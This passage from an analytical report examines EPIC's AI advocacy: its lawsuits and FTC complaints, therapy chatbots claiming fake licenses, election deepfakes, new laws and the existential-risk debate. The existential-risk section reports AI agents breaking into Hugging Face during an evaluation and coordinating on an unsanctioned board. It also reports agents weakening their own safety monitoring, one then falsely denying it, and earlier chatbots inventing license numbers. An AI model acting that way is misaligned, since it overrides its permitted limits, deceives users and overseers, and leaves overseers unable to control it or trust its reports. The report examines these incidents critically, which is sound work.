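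Later that year, EPIC and the National Association of Consumer Advocates sued RentGrow, which produces automated reports on prospective tenants for landlords. According to EPIC's *Annual Report*, the groups allege that the reports contain serious errors and biases, and that RentGrow doesn't vet the outside data it uses or monitor its service for mistakes. They sued under the D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act, which, unlike the FTC Act, lets nonprofits sue on behalf of consumers.

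Because a defendant that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default, RentGrow had to admit or deny each allegation, and in December 2025 it admitted that it had contracted with the D.C. Housing Authority. If a case goes far enough, the plaintiffs can also demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which could produce the validation studies that EPIC had tried to get through records requests. A judge can then order the company to change its practices.

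In a lawsuit, however, the plaintiffs must prove their claims, and a court can keep commercially sensitive documents from the public. The parties can also settle without any finding on whether the reports were accurate. RentGrow's answer is the latest known step in the case, and neither side has announced a judgment or settlement.

### OpenAI

EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, filed on 29 October 2024, alleges that OpenAI took personal information from the web without people's consent, trained models that produce false and biased output, and supplied those models to outside developers without adequate safeguards. Schroeder told the news service MLex that EPIC chose OpenAI for its "first complaint" because of the company's outsized influence.

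The FTC had been investigating OpenAI under consumer protection law since 2023. EPIC wanted the agency to examine more closely what other companies did with OpenAI's models. Developers could connect products to the models, or build custom chatbots and offer them in OpenAI's GPT Store. By early 2024 there were more than 3 million custom chatbots.

This time EPIC relied on news reports, published research and OpenAI's own policies rather than a collection of government records, and some of the evidence is weaker than the complaint suggests. For example, the complaint says that My AI, a Snapchat chatbot built with OpenAI's technology, coached a 13-year-old girl on deceiving her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man. The source is a social media post about an adult who had signed up as a 13-year-old to test the chatbot. The test exposed a dangerous failure, but no child received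 that advice. The complaint also says that a 2023 leak compromised the personal and credit card data of millions. OpenAI's incident report said that payment details may have been exposed for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

The deception claim has better support. OpenAI said on its help page that its models "do not contain or store copies of information that they learn from". Researchers at Google DeepMind and five universities showed in 2023 that certain prompts could make ChatGPT output passages from its training data, including personal information. EPIC goes too far when it says that ChatGPT can "directly access" the training dataset, because the model had memorized the passages. But memorization makes the privacy problem harder to fix, since deleting the dataset would leave the passages in the model. EPIC asked the FTC to consider deletion of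 the models themselves.

To win on unfairness, EPIC would have to show that the harm outweighs the benefits. EPIC argues in its complaint that people got no benefit for unknowingly supplying their data. That is hard to accept, because EPIC also counts about 180 million ChatGPT users, and OpenAI had probably collected many of those users' data. EPIC's better argument is that any benefits would remain if OpenAI collected data more carefully and tested its products more. That depends on whether OpenAI could have built a comparable model that way, and EPIC offers little evidence on this point.

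When the FTC's investigation became public in July 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was confident it followed the law and designed its systems to learn about the world, not private individuals. EPIC filed its complaint after that investigation began, and the FTC has announced no action in response to the complaint.

### Winters and the therapy chatbots

At the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), Winters used a similar kind of complaint against chatbots that claim to be therapists. CFA's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025) concerns Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, which let users create characters for others to talk to. Winters signed it for CFA, and EPIC was one of 21 other organizations that joined. They sent it to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and the District of Columbia.

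CFA tested the products itself. It tried Character.AI's most popular therapist character, which had 46 million recorded interactions. The chatbot claimed two counseling credentials, then said its code of ethics prevented it from giving a license number. A therapist character on Meta's service gave license details for D.C., New York and Maryland, and then for 33 more jurisdictions.

In the most useful test, CFA created a character on Character.AI and described it as unlicensed. The chatbot still said it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a license number. CFA checked the state's social work register and found nobody with that number. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide, so a company could blame a user for creating a fake therapist. But here the user had described the character as unlicensed, and the false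 claim came from the company's model.

A handful of conversations can't show how often this happens. The tester also used a leading prompt, telling the chatbot they were glad to see that it was licensed. But someone looking for help might well write the same thing.

The second main charge concerned confidentiality. Chatbots on both services promised it, but the companies' policies let them use conversations for purposes such as marketing and product development. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use chatbot conversations to personalize advertising from 16 December. A coalition of 36 groups asked the FTC to stop the plan, according to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025). The groups cited Meta's existing settlement order and the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has not announced an order against the plan.

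Character.AI's main defense is that it warns users. Its popular therapist character carried a notice that it was "not a real person or licensed professional". CFA objected that the notice was in small type and disappeared as the conversation went on. Character.AI had started adding such warnings by October 2024, before the complaint.

In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating the same two services over claims about mental health. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and Character.AI's owner, to provide information about companion chatbots, mainly their effects on children. The FTC was conducting a study, not bringing a case against any company. Public Citizen, which had signed CFA's complaint, said the study must lead to enforceable guardrails.

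Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's owner on 1 May 2026, alleging that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake Pennsylvania license number. The state sued under its Medical Practice Act, which bars anyone without a license from claiming to be a medical professional. CFA had also accused the companies of enabling unlicensed practice, and had sent its complaint to Pennsylvania officials. But Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* credits an investigation by the state's AI task force and does not mention CFA. In Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws*, Winters welcomed the suit, and CFA mentioned its earlier complaint but did not claim that it led to the case.

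No court had ruled on the allegations when the law firm Duane Morris published its analysis, *No AI Law, No Problem*, that month. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* that in June, chatbots on five websites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licenses when journalists prompted them.

Some state legislatures have acted without waiting for the courts. Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). CFA's complaint may have helped bring about some of these bans, but Nevada's governor signed that state's law a few days before CFA filed the complaint.

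## The generative AI reports and the change of priorities

EPIC had been writing about generative AI for more than a year before it filed its complaint about OpenAI. Eight staff members contributed to EPIC's *Generating Harms* (2023), which came out in May, about six months after ChatGPT. "While generative AI may be new, its harms are not," Winters wrote in the introduction. A year later, *Generating Harms II* (Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, 2024) added chapters on elections, privacy, content licensing and the spread of low-quality AI material online.

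### Two lists of harms

In most chapters, EPIC's lawyers describe a problem, name the types of harm it causes, give examples (mostly from news reports) and propose remedies. They take the types from two existing lists. The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove drew up the first to show courts that privacy violations cause real injuries. Its seven types are physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms include manipulation, coercion and failing to inform people. The second list, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini has promoted, covers harms caused by algorithms. Its three types are loss of opportunity, such as in hiring or housing; economic loss, such as through worse credit terms; and social stigmatization, which includes surveillance and loss of liberty.

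Sorting cases this way can expose gaps in the law. EPIC noted in 2023 that many laws on nonconsensual pornography applied only if the publisher meant to cause harm. Someone who circulates a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image or video, may not expect the victim to see it, but the victim can still suffer psychological and reputational harm. Congress closed part of this gap in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Publishing such a fake of an adult without consent can now be a crime if the publisher either intended harm or caused it, including psychological, financial or reputational harm.

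### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to "save their votes" for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician to make the recording with AI. Fergusson and colleagues use the call as an example in their elections chapter, but they list harms for the chapter as a whole, so readers must work out which ones apply to the call.

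The clearest harm is to autonomy. The call gave voters a false reason to stay home, since voting in a primary does not use up a vote in November. Anyone who believed it might later have felt foolish, which is a psychological harm, and the call made Biden appear to discourage his own supporters, which could hurt his reputation. The second list hardly applies, because it mainly concerns systems that make decisions about people. Its "loss of opportunity" covers areas such as jobs, insurance and housing, but not voting. Neither list covers damage to the election itself, so Fergusson and colleagues added a "societal" category for lost trust in government and voting.

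This exercise identifies who was hurt and how, but not how many voters stayed home or how much the cloned voice mattered. The same chapter describes robocalls that Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman made in 2020, warning Black New Yorkers that if they voted by mail, their personal information would go to law enforcement and debt collectors. Those calls did not need generative AI. A trusted voice probably makes a lie more convincing, but EPIC does not measure the difference.

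### Counting harms and measuring persuasion

Collected cases can prove that a harm occurs but not how often, because EPIC picked them for being harmful and did not count the uses that went well. A few of its examples do include a total. The technology site CNET corrected 41 of 77 stories it had written with AI, but that error rate covers only one site and one early tool. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Google's Bard chatbot on 100 conspiracy theories, Bard produced text supporting 78 of them. The test measured how easily someone could misuse Bard rather than what ordinary users saw.

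Some of the cases are also weaker than they look. In its 2023 list of "real examples of harm", EPIC wrote that ChatGPT had encouraged someone to commit suicide. EPIC probably named the wrong product, because the case in the news that spring involved a Belgian man who had been talking to Eliza, a chatbot on another company's app, Chai. Under "threats of physical harm", EPIC listed someone who used ChatGPT to choose which nationalities should be tortured. The output was bigoted, but EPIC didn't identify anyone who was endangered by it.

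One of EPIC's predictions has held up poorly. Fergusson and colleagues warned of "model collapse", in which AI models would train on other models' output from the web and get worse until they were useless. They relied on experiments in which researchers trained each new model on the output of the one before. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models did not collapse if researchers added synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Models have improved greatly since EPIC made the prediction.

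The warnings about elections are harder to judge. Fergusson and colleagues wrote that AI was turning manageable problems into "devastating attacks" on trust in elections. In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists whose criticism of chatbots EPIC had quoted in 2023, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and concluded that people could have made much of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

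Later experiments found that chatbots can be very persuasive in conversation. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

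*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy for eight weeks moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. EPIC was right that AI can influence voters, but it concentrated on fakes and large volumes of content and said much less about chatbots that argue openly. The experiments don't show that AI has changed an election result. Participants had agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

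### What became law

The authorities had trouble finding a law that fit the Biden robocall. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on robocalls. Fergusson and colleagues write that this made such calls illegal, although a caller may still use an artificial voice with the recipient's consent. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million, but for faking the caller ID rather than for using an AI-generated voice. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. EPIC wanted Congress to pass the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, which would ban deliberately misleading voters by any means, but Congress did not pass it before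 the 2024 election.

EPIC's broader recommendations have made some progress, mostly in the states. EPIC wanted a data minimization law that would restrict the use of personal data to train AI, and it urged Congress to pass the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, but that bill had expired with the previous Congress four months earlier. Maryland later passed a privacy law that limits companies' data collection. The law took effect in October 2025, and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, called it one of the strongest in the country. But it exempts publicly available information, which is much of what AI developers collect from the web.

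EPIC also asked lawmakers not to give generative AI companies broad immunity, whether under Section 230 or otherwise. In 2023 two senators proposed a bill stating that Section 230 does not protect generative AI. The bill did not pass, which left the question to the courts.

EPIC proposed that a business using AI output should be jointly liable with the company behind the AI for harm caused by that output. A California law in force since January 2026 is a small step toward this. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove each defendant's responsibility.

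The fourth recommendation was to seek court orders halting generative AI systems that lack safeguards. EPIC's model was Italy, where the privacy regulator, not a court, got OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, lets people sue if they are injured by violations involving "companion" chatbots, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. They can seek a court order as well as damages, but the law does not cover other kinds of generative AI.

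### The dispute over existential risk

Winters and Schroeder each used an introduction to play down existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take control from it. Winters called such risks "speculative" and compared them to *I, Robot*. Schroeder described them as an industry "effort to distract us" from present harms. In *Generative AI Potential Benefits are Overshadowed by Actual Harms* (2024), a press release for the second report, EPIC complained that discussions of harm are often about hypothetical harms that "evoke science fiction".

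There are two independent claims here. One is that the danger is too speculative to guide policy. The other is that talking about it helps companies, because they can appear responsible about a distant catastrophe while resisting rules on how they collect data or test products today. EPIC offers little evidence that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments did not test whether legislators or companies get distracted.

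Researchers who take loss of control seriously reply that policymakers should address both. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that developers do not know how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. A capable system with the wrong goal could have reason to avoid human control, because people might otherwise stop it. If it could also copy itself or break into computers, people might not be able to regain control. EPIC's method requires regulators to wait for collected cases, but on this view they can't, because the first serious case might be irreversible.

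Evidence from 2026 makes loss of control look much less like science fiction. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In October, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described two cases that month in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

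Some of this evidence also supports EPIC's side. METR found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is very different from seeking power. Existing law may also be able to handle such incidents. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Human extinction is still a forecast, but developers have now lost control of agents on a small scale, so "speculative" no longer describes the whole category well.

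The break-in also shows a gap in EPIC's remedies. Schroeder said in the press release that companies should not deploy generative AI if they can't do so safely. That principle would not have prevented this attack, which began during an evaluation, before any decision to deploy.

### Chatbots join the agenda

If generative AI's harms are old, as Winters wrote, EPIC does not need new priorities to address them. EPIC made this argument in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), which Fergusson and two colleagues sent that June to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary technical standards. NIST had drafted a list of twelve generative AI risks, and EPIC advised it to treat them "as extensions of traditional AI and automated decision-making risks". Developers could then manage them with familiar methods such as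 impact assessments, accuracy tests and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

EPIC did not hold to this completely. It asked NIST to add a thirteenth risk, the flood of synthetic content and its effect on future models. It also wanted NIST to merge "confabulation", in which a model states falsehoods as fact, with risks such as deliberate disinformation, because both mislead people. But the remedies differ, since a more accurate model will make fewer mistakes but may be just as useful to a propagandist. In its final version that July, NIST kept the two separate and left the list at twelve.

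In June 2024, EPIC's AI and human rights page listed five areas of focus: criminal justice, AI policy, commercial use, government use, and screening and scoring. By August 2026, EPIC had added chatbots and risk assessments to the list and removed a sentence urging governments to use the Universal Guidelines.

EPIC's slogan for the new area is that chatbots are "products, not people", and it compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. The comparison matters legally because people injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving carelessness. It also helps answer companies' claims that their chatbots' output is protected speech. *Generating Harms* already had a chapter on product liability.

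*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) turned it into model legislation that lawmakers can adapt. Bouffard works for Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The bill covers chatbot users of all ages, according to EPIC's page on it. It would stop companies from using conversations for targeted advertising and from training on children's input, and would require adults' consent before training on theirs. It would also bar chatbots from claiming that they can give qualified medical advice, one of the things Winters had complained about in the therapy chatbots.

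EPIC announced in *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) that more than 70 organizations had endorsed the model bill. They included The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so people who disagree about existential risk can still support the same bill.

Legislators have introduced the model more often than they have enacted it. Williams testified in March 2026 for Maryland bills based on it, but at the end of May the Maryland General Assembly's index listed them without the chapter numbers that enacted bills receive. In July two members of Congress introduced a federal version. According to EPIC (2026), it would add monthly assessments of risks such as emotional dependence, and let individuals sue. In August EPIC wrote that legislators had introduced the model in "several states" but named none that had enacted it.

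EPIC was partly following lawmakers here. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states in early 2026. A group that advises legislatures would have had to take a position on them regardless of its own priorities. EPIC did not support all of them as written. In written testimony, it told Maryland lawmakers that a rival bill, H.B. 952, was "unworkable" without amendments and open to a First Amendment challenge.

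### The older work continues

A month after the second generative AI report, EPIC published a guide to judging AI bills that was mainly about automated decisions. *AI Legislation Scorecard* (Williams, 2024) sets out ten criteria, including data minimization, independent audits, a ban on algorithmic discrimination, and the right to sue. Despite its name, it has no points or weights. Most of the requirements concern "consequential" uses of AI, such as those that affect someone's rights or access to services. A few provisions cover generative AI, such as those on labels for AI-generated content and payment for people whose work developers use in training.

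Williams would bar unexplainable systems from consequential uses and would give people an explanation of how a system produced its output. Developers can't yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular answer, so a strict version of this rule would keep such models out of decisions on hiring or benefits, even where tests showed that they made fewer mistakes than the staff they replaced.

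EPIC also spent two years on risk assessments, California's term for a kind of impact assessment. Winters (2023) announced the project in *Assessing the Assessments*, five months after *Generating Harms*. The final report, also titled *Assessing the Assessments* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), defines automated systems by outputs such as scores, classifications and recommendations. HireVue appears again in the case of an Indigenous and Deaf woman who had to use its video interviews, which relied on speech recognition to transcribe answers. The employer rejected her, then advised her to improve her oral communication.

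Some of the evidence in this report is better than in the generative AI reports because researchers had measured errors. A study of 27,000 patients tested sepsis prediction software from Epic Systems, a health technology company unrelated to EPIC, and found that it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Tobin-Miyaji also gives the software's accuracy as about 63%, but that figure measures how well the software ranks patients by risk, and random guessing would score 50%.

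EPIC wants companies to complete assessments before they deploy a system, send them to regulators routinely and make them public. California's privacy agency proposed a draft of its rules that Tobin-Miyaji called diluted, then finalized the rules in September 2025. Companies must send the agency a summary, but they have to send the full assessment only if the agency asks for it.

Since then, the program has taken up surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to set a different price for each customer. On 12 March 2026, while Williams was testifying about chatbots in Maryland, the program's director, Schroeder, appeared before a Colorado committee to support a bill on algorithms that set individual prices and wages, according to EPIC (2026). Tobin-Miyaji testified on pricing in Maryland in February and in New York City in June.

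This work has already contributed to a law. On 28 April Maryland's governor signed a bill that bans grocers and delivery services from using personal data to set higher prices. The Office of the Governor of Maryland describes the ban as the first of its kind in the country. EPIC testified for the bill and asked for changes to strengthen it, but it deserves only part of the credit because the governor's administration had requested the bill (Maryland General Assembly, 2026).

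The program has therefore added work on chatbots while continuing its work on automated decisions, which now mostly concerns businesses. Its investigations of government software have become less visible. In June 2026 the latest update on EPIC's *Government Use of AI* page was the 2024 scorecard, and the only recent publication listed was *Outsourced & Automated*, from 2023. The page still included the claim that no state had passed a law to make such tools more transparent, although Connecticut had done so in 2023. EPIC has published no comparable investigation of government systems on the page since, though it may still be requesting records.
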